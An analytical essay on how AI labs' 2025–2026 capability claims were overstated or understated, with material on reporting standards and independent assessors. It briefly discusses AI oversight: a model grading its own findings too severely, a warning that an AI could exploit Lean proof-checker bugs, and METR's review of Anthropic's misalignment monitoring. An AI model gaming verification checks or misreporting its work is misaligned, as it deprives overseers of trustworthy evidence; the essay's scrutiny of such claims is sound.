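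The team had experiments to support the hypothesis and published them in *Cell* later in 2025, so its correctness was never seriously in doubt. The hypothesis was only partly new. No earlier paper stated the full mechanism, so the system could not have just looked it up, as with the forgotten Erdős solutions, but the remaining step was short for anyone who had the 2023 paper and the right question. Gowers's proposal to measure a proof's difficulty by the number of hints an expert would need also suits this case. The question was a large hint, because it pointed the system to something about tails and species worth explaining. To get a baseline, somebody could give the same page to several microbiologists outside the group and count how many rank the idea first.

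Specialists objected more strongly to the novelty of another result. The system had suggested drugs for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, and some of them worked in laboratory tissue. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told New Scientist that the drugs were all well-established treatments for reducing scarring, and that there was "nothing new here". The tests could confirm that the drugs worked, but judging whether the idea was new required someone who knew the field.

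### A cell model and an old cancer drug

In October 2025 Google announced that C2S-Scale, a model it had built with Yale University to analyse individual cells, had generated a "novel hypothesis" about cancer. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, which helps the immune system recognise a tumour, but some tumours display too few. The researchers used the model to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs, looking for one that would increase the display only where a weak immune signal, interferon, was already present.

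The model selected silmitasertib, which blocks an enzyme called CK2. The researchers tested it on a type of human cell that was absent from the model's training data. The drug alone had no effect on antigen display and a low dose of interferon had a modest one, but the two together increased it by roughly 50%. This is a success for the model's prediction that the drug would need the interferon. But a 50% increase in cells in a dish doesn't show that a patient's tumour would shrink.

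Companies had already been testing silmitasertib in cancer patients for years. In 2018, researchers reported that blocking CK2 made an immunotherapy work better in mice, though they attributed this to an effect on certain immune cells, not to what the tumour cells displayed. Google acknowledged that CK2 was already known to influence the immune system. It claimed only that nobody had reported silmitasertib increasing this display, but a reader who saw just the words "novel" and "cancer" could easily have thought the drug itself was new.

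The model's contribution is harder to judge than in the co-scientist case. People designed the comparison between cells with and without interferon, which made the prediction interesting, and chose which candidate to describe. Google said 10 to 30% of the drugs the model highlighted already had a known link to the effect and the rest were surprises, but its announcement gave laboratory results for only one surprise, silmitasertib. If the researchers tested ten others and all ten failed, that result would still be correct, but the model would be a much less useful guide to which drug to try next.

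## What the specialists knew, and how the claims were distorted

An outsider could have misread any of the nine claims by not knowing one background fact. The table lists that fact for each claim, along with the check that settled the most and the claim's status in early December 2026.

| Claim | Fact most readers lacked | Check that settled most | How it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved ten unsolved Erdős problems; a later model disproved the unit distance conjecture | "Open" on the website meant only that its owner knew of no solution | Looking up the old papers; number theorists reading the new proof | OpenAI's staff deleted the first claim; mathematicians confirmed the second |
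| A model solved or advanced 372 open problems | It had tried about 4,000, and some Lean code proves less than the paper claims | Comparing the Lean statements with the theorems | OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts; experts have judged few of the rest closely |
| OpenAI's model probably solved six of ten First Proof problems | Staff had steered the model and sometimes picked its best attempt | Organisers running the systems themselves, with blind grading | OpenAI cut six to five; later models did well under stricter rules |
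| Claude halved the key strength of HAWK | Half the bits means the square root of the work | Running the attack on the smallest version | Confirmed, and the designers withdrew HAWK |
| Mythos Preview was a leap in finding and exploiting flaws | Finding and exploiting are separate skills | Exploit tests that gave every model the same flaws | Strong for exploiting, modest for finding |
| Over 90% of the reviewed Glasswing findings were real | A real bug may not be a vulnerability | Maintainers grading the reports | Most are real defects, but the model often rated them too severely |
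| AI did 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign | Reports of this kind normally include indicators of compromise | None that outsiders could carry out | Plausible and unverified |
| Models might help novices with biological weapons | High exam scores say little about laboratory work | A trial with 153 novices | No large effect found for mid-2025 models; no public trial of newer ones |
| GPT-6 can design proteins; Google's system solved a superbug puzzle in two days | Designers usually get 10 to 15% of binders to work; a 2023 paper held half of the superbug answer | Laboratory binding tests; reading the 2023 paper | The proteins bind at an ordinary rate; the hypothesis was right and partly new |

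Few of these claims were false. The claim that the ten problems were "previously unsolved" was, and mathematical errors invalidated one of OpenAI's First Proof answers and three of its manuscripts. More often, the claim was defensible but readers took it to mean something else.

### What outsiders were missing

Knowledge of earlier results is the hardest of these gaps to fill, because nobody has recorded them all in one place. The people who filled it had usually done the earlier work themselves. Bloom kept the list of Erdős problems, Yuen had proved the weaker theorem about quantum games, Ducas had helped to design HAWK, and Penadés's group had written the 2023 paper. A lab can easily find such people and ask them before it publishes. They are not quite neutral, though, because a new result may look minor to someone who did the work leading up to it.

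A field's usual success rate is much easier for specialists to explain to outsiders. People who don't know it can misread results. An 11% hit rate sounds like failure but is ordinary in protein design. GPT-6 Astra's 56% on the virology test is far above the experts' average, though it sounds like a poor exam result.

The significance of a result also depends on how thoroughly others have already searched the target. Suppose two programs each began with 100 flaws that AI tools can find, and earlier tools have removed 95 from the first and none from the second. A model that finds a fifth of the remaining flaws will report one in the first program and 20 in the second. A similar difference probably explains part of the gap between curl and Firefox. Finding little in a heavily searched target is therefore weaker evidence against a model, but a success there is more impressive, which is why the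 unit distance result counted for much more than the results on obscure Erdős problems.

Technical measures such as "half the key strength", "high severity" and "true-positive rate" confuse readers because their specialist meanings differ from their ordinary ones. Any practitioner could explain the difference in a minute, and a lab could usually prevent the confusion by adding a sentence.

Expertise doesn't reveal how many attempts a lab made to get a result. Specialists can't tell from their training how many mathematical problems OpenAI tried before August 2026, or how many cryptographic schemes Claude studied without result. Only the lab knows, unless outsiders run the test themselves.

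### How claims grew

Claims grew in a handful of ways, some of them at the lab and some after the claim had left it.

- Someone dropped a qualification between one post and the next. Sellke's problems "listed as open" became Weil's "previously unsolved" ones.
- The denominator was missing. OpenAI announced ten solutions in August 2026 and no failures.
- The model graded its own work. Mythos Preview called its findings in curl "confirmed", and most of the Erdős answers that Google DeepMind's system had passed turned out to be fundamentally flawed.
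- A best case stood in for the typical one. The price of the one run that found the famous OpenBSD flaw says little about the price of the whole search.
- A check covered less than the claim beside it, as when Lean verified a corollary in the paper on Lech's conjecture and not the conjecture.

Omitting denominators is probably a more harmful habit than dropping qualifications, because reading both posts reveals a dropped qualification but not a missing denominator.

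Modest overstatements also multiply. Suppose a lab reports 100 serious flaws, but only 90 are real and maintainers would call only 45 of those serious. If an older tool would have found 15 of the 45, the new model accounts for only 30. No single correction cuts the count by more than half, but the reported figure is more than three times too high.

Commentators added their own inferences to the labs' claims. In April 2026 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours Podcast, described Mythos Preview as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later retracted the claim in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and explained how he had reached it. The model seemed able to find major flaws in every important browser and operating system, which he took to put it close to the best state hacking groups. Those groups can break into any normal device with enough effort,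 so he thought the model probably could too. He now points out that iPhones are very hard to attack, that Anthropic had not published enough to show the model could break into almost any device, and that finding flaws is different from combining them into a break-in. Such an argument works only if every step is right. If three independent steps each had an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be only 51%.

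### How claims shrank

Sceptics made errors that mirror these.

- They took one hard target as typical. One accepted vulnerability in curl became evidence about the model in general, although other AI tools had been scanning curl for months.
- They treated an easier task as the same task. Eight cheap models recognised the FreeBSD flaw when Fort showed them the function that contained it. Finding that function in a whole project is much of the work.
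- They applied an old model's result to new ones. The trial with 153 novices tested models such as o3, which scored 43.8% on the virology test, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. GPT-6 Astra has since done clearly better.
- A sceptic's interest went unstated. Schneier cited AISLE's experiment, and a reader who saw only the citation would not have learned that he reportedly advises the company.
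- They read "no significant difference" as "no difference".

Headlines can understate a model's abilities as well as exaggerate them. *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a Reuters story in Insurance Journal, says that early fears "are looking overstated", which is more tentative than its headline. In the story, Isaac Evans, who runs Semgrep, calls the model "a real technical advance" but objects to the scale of the public response. Another person, who had early access, found that the model needed less detailed instructions than earlier models. Both were sceptical about the consequences, but a reader of the headline could easily think they doubted the model's ability.

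Some claims were overstated and others understated, so readers can't correct for the errors by discounting every announcement by a fixed amount. Doing so would have worked well for the ten Erdős problems but badly for HAWK.

### Paper, press release, news

Researchers were studying where exaggeration enters the news, mostly in medicine, before AI labs began making these claims. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the papers they described and the 668 resulting news stories. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper in any of three ways.

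| Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases | Share of stories when the release exaggerated | Share of stories when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented more firmly as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results from animals or cells applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

By a rough calculation from these figures, 70 to 85% of the exaggerated stories followed a release that already exaggerated. The data can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, but journalists clearly did not invent most of it. The universities also seem to have gained little from exaggerating. News outlets covered 57% of the releases that overstated a cause and 50% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Releases with a caveat about cause were covered no less often than those without.

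Some of the exaggeration starts even earlier, in the paper's own abstract. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* traces 41 medical trials from abstract to news. Press releases put a favourable spin on the result in 16 of the 17 trials where the abstract had already done so, but in only three of the 24 where it had not.

The general lesson probably applies to AI too, perhaps more strongly. Weil's post, the title of OpenAI's protein paper and Anthropic's "thousands of requests per second" all came from the companies. Journalists also made some errors, such as reporting "10,000 critical vulnerabilities" when Anthropic had called the flaws high or critical.

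The percentages don't apply to AI labs' claims. Sumner and colleagues could use a peer-reviewed paper as the baseline, but a lab often writes the paper, the announcement and the staff posts itself, before any outsider has reviewed the work. The study's categories also leave out missing denominators and overstated novelty, the most common problems in AI claims. The finding that exaggeration brings little coverage may not hold for a company that also addresses investors, customers and possible recruits, and whose employees can reach 100,000 people without a journalist.

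*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) counts sensational words in the abstracts of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Their frequency rose by about half, from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, and rose far more slowly in papers from other fields. The count measures tone rather than accuracy, and some of the results in this period were remarkable enough to justify strong words.

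### How well experts predict AI

Specialists judged finished work well in the nine cases, but they have been much worse at predicting what models will do next.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction. One question was when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the experts had given that date a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other AI tests, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.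 The experts were less wrong about AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers. Neither the experts nor the superforecasters, taken individually, beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Practice seems to help with forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023 in which machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on AI tests. By the second year the researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

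Mathematics surprised people most. In August and September 2025, 277 experts on the institute's standing panel, LEAP, estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. *Wave 2* (2025) gives their median estimates as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem a year later. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and that independent mathematicians used several Lean checkers to confirm that every step was valid.

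Events given a 10% chance should happen a tenth of the time, so one such event doesn't show that the panel judged badly. The panel consisted of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, and few of them can have been specialists in these problems. Some gave low numbers because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which delays the award but doesn't make a solution less likely. But many of the other reasons look weak in hindsight. Panellists argued that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years, and that current models could apply known techniques but lacked the creativity for such work. One cited a June 2025 remark by the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems, that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them.

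Recent successes had not prepared people much better. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, calls the proof a huge surprise even after OpenAI's October release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that in July the forecast date for a proof on the forecasting site Metaculus was still in the 2040s, and just before the announcement it was about 2035. Many forecasters there rarely update their numbers, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. After the announcement, the price on prediction markets for a resolution of P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

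### Two forecasts about biology

In biology, the experts erred in both directions. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but when the institute and SecureBio checked in April 2025, within months of the survey, o3 had already reached it.

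In a second study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the trial with 153 novices before its results were known. The table shows each group's median forecasts of how many novices would complete the three core tasks, and the last column gives the ratio of the two medians.

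| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists did worst, but there were so few of them that the gap between them and the other groups could be chance. Judging by the ratios, their main mistake seems to have been expecting nearly a third of novices to succeed without any AI, perhaps because the work had long been routine for them. They expected a smaller proportional gain from AI than the superforecasters did.

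Experts in this field therefore underestimated how soon a model would pass a virology test and overestimated how much models would help beginners in the lab. Predicting what models can do in a field requires knowledge of the models as well as the field. A virologist can tell why a dish of cells died, but predicting the trial's result also required knowing what a 2025 model would say to a beginner who described the dish badly, and whether the beginner would follow the advice.

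The experts may also not know how they will react to new evidence. In the first study they said success on the virology test would raise the risk fivefold. By the second study a model, o3, had succeeded, yet the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. This is only weak evidence, because the participants and the wording differed somewhat and some participants may not have heard about o3. After Parry and colleagues told them the trial's result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. They expected only 7% of the AI group to finish if somebody repeated the trial with 2026 models.

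None of this undermines the specialists' verdicts on finished work. Litt could check the unit distance proof without having predicted it.

### Goldman's novice and the Mythos dispute

When experts disagree, a reader who can't check the claim still has to decide whom to believe. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence such a reader can use: the arguments the experts exchange, the number of other experts on each side, the disagreeing experts' credentials, their interests and their track records. In spring 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla disagreed with Fort, Stenberg and Schneier over Mythos Preview, and their dispute is a good test of the list.

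A novice can't judge most of the arguments directly, but can watch who responds to objections. After a reader objected, Fort repeated his test with patched code and published results that weakened his case. Wiblin, on the other side, withdrew his claim about breaking into almost any computer. These concessions make both men easier to trust and give a novice two arguments to drop, but they don't show who was right about the model.

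Credentials help even less, because nearly everyone involved had excellent ones. Those credentials were in software security, but the dispute was partly about what a new model could do.

Experts' interests look like a more promising guide to whom to trust, but they can still mislead a novice. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company funding. Among the main sceptics of Mythos Preview, only Stenberg had no known commercial interest, so a novice who went by interests would follow him and conclude that the excitement was mostly marketing. Stenberg was reliable about curl, but he was a poor guide to the model's other abilities because he had never tested its exploits, where its lead was largest.

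Several experts who agree provide more evidence than one only if their opinions are partly independent, as Goldman shows with likelihood ratios. Suppose a novice starts at 50%, and an expert is three times as likely to call a claim exaggerated if it really is. One such verdict raises the novice's belief that the claim is exaggerated to 75%, and five independent ones raise it to 99.6%. If the other four experts would repeat the first one's opinion whether or not it was true, the novice's belief should stay at 75%. Schneier relied on AISLE's experiment, so his agreement with Fort was weaker evidence than a second experiment would have been. Wiblin cited Anthropic's own count of 181 Firefox exploits against two, so on that point he added little to Anthropic's evidence. Goldman allows that someone who examines another expert's reasons, and would have noticed a mistake, adds some evidence. Coady,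 in *When experts disagree*, thinks even this is too strict. He argues that the principle Goldman uses to give less weight to dependent opinions is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because anyone can eventually check some expert claims. For example, anyone can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse by watching for it. Wiblin expected Anthropic's claims to become checkable in a similar way, since the company had published hashes of flaws it had not yet disclosed. But a matching hash doesn't show that a flaw is serious. Experts had to judge that, and in November the maintainers still disagreed with the model's assessments of how serious many of the flaws were.

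A person's track record on one question about AI is also a poor guide to their accuracy on another. Superforecasters made the best predictions about the novice trial and the worst about AI test scores. A method's track record may be more useful. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) observed on 20 November that no AI result with a Lean proof had yet been retracted, while several without one had failed. A novice can check that record without knowing any mathematics. Aaronson, a computer scientist, also warned that Lean has bugs which a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit, so the record is no guarantee.

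*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman, and doubts that assessing the experts will reliably lead a novice to a better-justified belief. The Mythos dispute partly supports that view, for a reason that Goldman's set-up leaves out. His novice hears two experts contradict each other, but in the Mythos dispute the two sides' claims were compatible. Fort and Stenberg were mostly right that other tools could find many of the same flaws, and Anthropic was right that its model was far better at exploiting them. A novice who trusted only one side would have rejected something true. It would have been more useful to ask each expert exactly what they had tested.

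## Reporting practices that let outsiders judge a claim

Several specialists in the nine cases had to guess at information the lab already had, such as how many problems its model had tried. A lab can publish most of this information with little effort. The most detailed rules for publishing it cover tests of chemical and biological knowledge, where labs also have some of the best reasons for secrecy.

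### STREAM's 28 criteria

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist of 28 criteria, in six groups, for the part of a system card that reports question-based tests of chemical and biological dangers. Its eight developers, from organisations including SecureBio and METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models), consulted 23 experts, some at AI companies.

| Group | Criteria | What the lab should report | Mistake this helps prevent |
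|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | What the test measures, which scores would be reassuring or alarming, an example question | Treating an exam score as laboratory skill |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of questions, who or what graded them, whether graders agreed | Comparing scores from different versions of a test |
| Getting answers from the model | 3 | Exact model version, active safety filters, prompts and tools | Mistaking a refusal or a poor set-up for inability |
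| Performance | 3 | Typical and best scores, uncertainty, number of runs | Taking the best run for a normal one |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human participants were and how they were tested, or another comparison | Believing "better than experts" without knowing which experts |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, any disagreements | Choosing the standard after seeing the score |

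Under STREAM, a lab earns half a point for meeting a criterion's stated minimum and a full point for meeting the whole criterion. In one of STREAM's example answers, a lab registers with an outside body, before the test, how it will interpret the scores. A score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill, while a higher score will be only minor evidence that the model has it. Registering this in advance prevents the lab from deciding after the test that a score of 70% was reassuring.

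Under the STREAM checklist, information counts only if it is in the system card, so readers don't have to look for the human scores in another paper. STREAM's developers wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. The checklist grades only the reporting, so a lab could get full marks for a badly designed test if it described the design well enough for others to see what was wrong.

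### Three system cards from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three researchers who had all helped write STREAM applied it to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 could apply to one test. For 16 of the 23, at least one card met the minimum on at least one test, but no card came close to meeting 16 on a single test. OpenAI's card met at least the minimum on 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and eight of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google's was five of 19.

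Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, but none reported both confidence intervals and human scores. Google left out the human scores, and the other two left out the confidence intervals. When researchers added expert scores to Google's six results, Gemini was ahead on three and plausibly level with the experts on the other three. The comparison on the virology test needs care because the experts had taken a harder version than the model.

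The choice of test version can also hide progress. OpenAI used a multiple-choice form of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and its card showed no improvement from the older model o1 to o3, which both scored 59%. SecureBio later gave both models a harder form, in which they had to select every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the card came out, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it, but a warning that the easier form might no longer distinguish between good models would have helped.

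All three cards failed to meet the same seven criteria. None included an example question, a full account of how the lab had got the best performance from the model, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the lab's conclusion. Anthropic described one private test only as 33 questions about biological weapons, including steps towards making them, so a reader couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project.

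The missing example questions are hard to defend on safety grounds. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published by the labs' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends publishing one question with any hazardous details removed.

The scores involve some judgement. Two of the researchers usually graded each test separately before all three discussed it, and they invited the companies to object. The cards also predate STREAM, so the results don't show how well labs report now. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra does better on at least one point by giving two sets of scores, one with refusals counted as wrong and one with them counted as right.

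*Evaluation Cards*, a 2026 project, collects results that others have reported. By its own count, it held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 4 June. The collection makes models easier to compare, but it can't supply details that a lab never published.

### Which people did the model beat?

Under STREAM, a lab that compares its model with people must describe who the participants were, how it recruited them, how they scored, how their test differed from the model's, and what the lab did to get their best work. SecureBio's 36 virologists, for example, answered questions from their own specialities. They would probably have done worse on other questions, which would have made the same model look more impressive.

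The number of experts tested also matters. Suppose experts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average of 36 experts is then uncertain by about 5 points either way, and the average of five experts by about 19. A model that beat the average of five experts by 15 points might therefore be no better than the average expert.

The test-takers' time and motivation are easier to overlook. Someone given ten minutes per question may do much worse than someone given an hour, and someone whose pay doesn't depend on the score may give up early. Recruiting experts is expensive, but describing them takes only a paragraph. The Frontier Model Forum thinks publishing their scores is unlikely to add to the danger. Under STREAM, a lab that can't test people at all may explain why and use another comparison.

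The Forum is much more restrictive about uplift studies, and would share their detailed methods only among trusted organisations or keep them entirely private. That would have been a loss for the trial with 153 novices, because readers needed its design and counts to see that "no significant difference" did not rule out a doubling.

### Attempts, prompts and cost

A model that solves a problem in one try out of ten has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 tries. "The model solved it" can therefore mean that it solves the problem reliably or that it succeeded once in many tries. To distinguish these, a lab has to report how it chose the problems, how many times the model tried each one, what all the attempts cost and what people contributed. Adamczewski and Bloom did this in their test of Erdős problems, where including the failures raised the cost per solution about fortyfold.

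Reporting uncertainty also takes little effort. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On other questions of the same kind, its score could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87% may be no better. STREAM cites cases in which companies made their models look better by testing several versions to suit a particular benchmark, or by using a competitor's outdated score for comparison.

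Publishing failures is inexpensive for a lab, since it already has the records, but it shows competitors and customers what the model can't do. Prompts are more sensitive because they may contain valuable know-how. The experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted disagreed about whether labs should publish their methods for getting the best out of a model. The Forum suggests that a lab could at least say how many hours its staff spent on this work. Even from that figure, readers of a mathematical result could learn a good deal about how much people helped the model.

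Reporting standards don't yet reflect how much cost matters. No question on STREAM's checklist mentions it, and *EvalCards* (2025), another proposed format, lists computing cost as a field to consider in future work. The omission does little harm for a short question test, but it matters much more for a claim about solving open problems or finding software flaws, where a lab may have paid for thousands of failed runs.

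### Proving possession with a hash

Labs can't publish the details of an unpatched flaw, but they can publish a hash of those details and use it later to prove they had them. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when nearly all of Mythos Preview's findings were still unpatched. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. The lab writes a full description of the flaw and adds a long random number.
2. It puts the file through a public hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single letter changes the whole string. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.
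3. It publishes the string and keeps the file secret.
4. Once the maintainers have fixed the flaw, it publishes the file.
5. Anyone can put the file through the same function and compare the result with the string from step 3.

An outsider could try to guess the file's contents and test each guess. If the file gave only the number of the faulty line in curl, which has 178,000 lines of code, a computer could try every possibility in under a second. The random number makes such guessing hopeless. The lab also has no practical way to swap in another file later, because finding two files with the same SHA-256 hash would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

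A match shows when the lab had the file only if someone else kept a dated copy of the string, because the lab can edit its own website. A lab could also follow the same procedure for a flaw that doesn't exist, or for a trivial one it has labelled critical. Nor does a match show whether a model or an engineer found the flaw.

A lab could publish hashes of 1,000 guesses and later reveal only the 20 that were right. Readers therefore need to know what happened to every hash, including those whose guesses the lab never reveals. Anthropic's ledger is useful because it includes a count of withdrawn findings, though Garrity found other faults in it.

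The same method could help when a lab reports how many problems its model solved but not how many it tried. Before running the model, the lab could publish a hash of its problem list, then reveal the list with the results. This would stop it from quietly dropping the failures. The lab could still try the problems in secret beforehand and list only those the model had solved, so a list chosen by outsiders is better.

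### Rules for outside assessors

A lab that can't publish its evidence can show it to someone independent. Labs and governments both say they want this. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise, "where appropriate". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, calls outside evaluators "crucial".

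The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include SecureBio, has a standard for such work called AEF-1. Its main rules, as SecureBio applies them, are:

- The assessor asks for a version of the model without safety training, and says so publicly if its access was inadequate.
- It discloses its funding and never accepts payment that depends on the result.
- It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions.
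- It reports which tests and settings it used.
- The lab can ask it to remove confidential business information but can't remove unfavourable results. The assessor states whether any removal affects its conclusions.

SecureBio keeps some questions private and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest, which can reveal whether a model has seen the questions before. It gives companies only summary scores so that they can't train for particular tasks. Where it can, it also publishes its own report alongside the company's, so that readers don't have to rely on the company's choice of quotations. When OpenAI quoted Bloom's comments on the unit distance proof, it included the praise but left out the disappointment.

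SecureBio helped write the standard and is describing its own compliance. A reader can still check some of these promises, such as whether a report discloses funding.

### What METR saw in Anthropic's private reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend. METR read a fuller internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its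 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone who read only the public version could have reached the right verdict while trusting the monitoring too much. That matters for later models, because people can't take reassurance from limited ability once the models improve.

The private version also changed the meaning of a claim about research speed. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but most readers would probably have imagined a smaller number. METR suggested that "roughly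 two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

METR published that review on 5 November together with its own study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It estimated that improvement on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, but readers can't use the list to check the estimate.

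Anthropic's formal rights to block or redact publication were a poor guide to what the public would see. For the October review of misalignment, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same internal access as its own risk team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis. Yet in November Anthropic made extensive use of its right to redact, so the public saw less of the evidence even though METR's access had improved.

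### Can an assessor afford to offend a lab?

METR depends on Anthropic's permission to do this work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only powers that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

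Some details of the November assessment support the concern. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. METR disclosed all of this itself, which counts in its favour.

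METR has shown that it is willing to criticise Anthropic in public. Before the October and November reviews, it concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its case for very low risk from automated research. Nobody knows whether METR would publish a criticism that was likely to end its access.

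An assessor can more easily be independent of a lab for funding than for access. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first members. An assessor would then depend less on any one company's fees, but the company could still refuse to give it access. The Forum's members are also the companies under assessment.

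In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible along with their verdicts. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they could interpret the evidence themselves. They could also tell a good assessor from a lenient one, which is very hard to do from verdicts alone. Other labs could copy safety methods that they would seldom learn about privately. Six weeks after Cotra made this argument, Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from fully meeting that standard.

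### Who should see what?

The Frontier Model Forum's answer for biological tests is to divide the information into three tiers.

| Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Type of test, background of the participants, an example question, main results, limitations |
| Trusted governments, researchers and other developers | Detailed threat scenarios, full methods, how the lab got the best out of the model |
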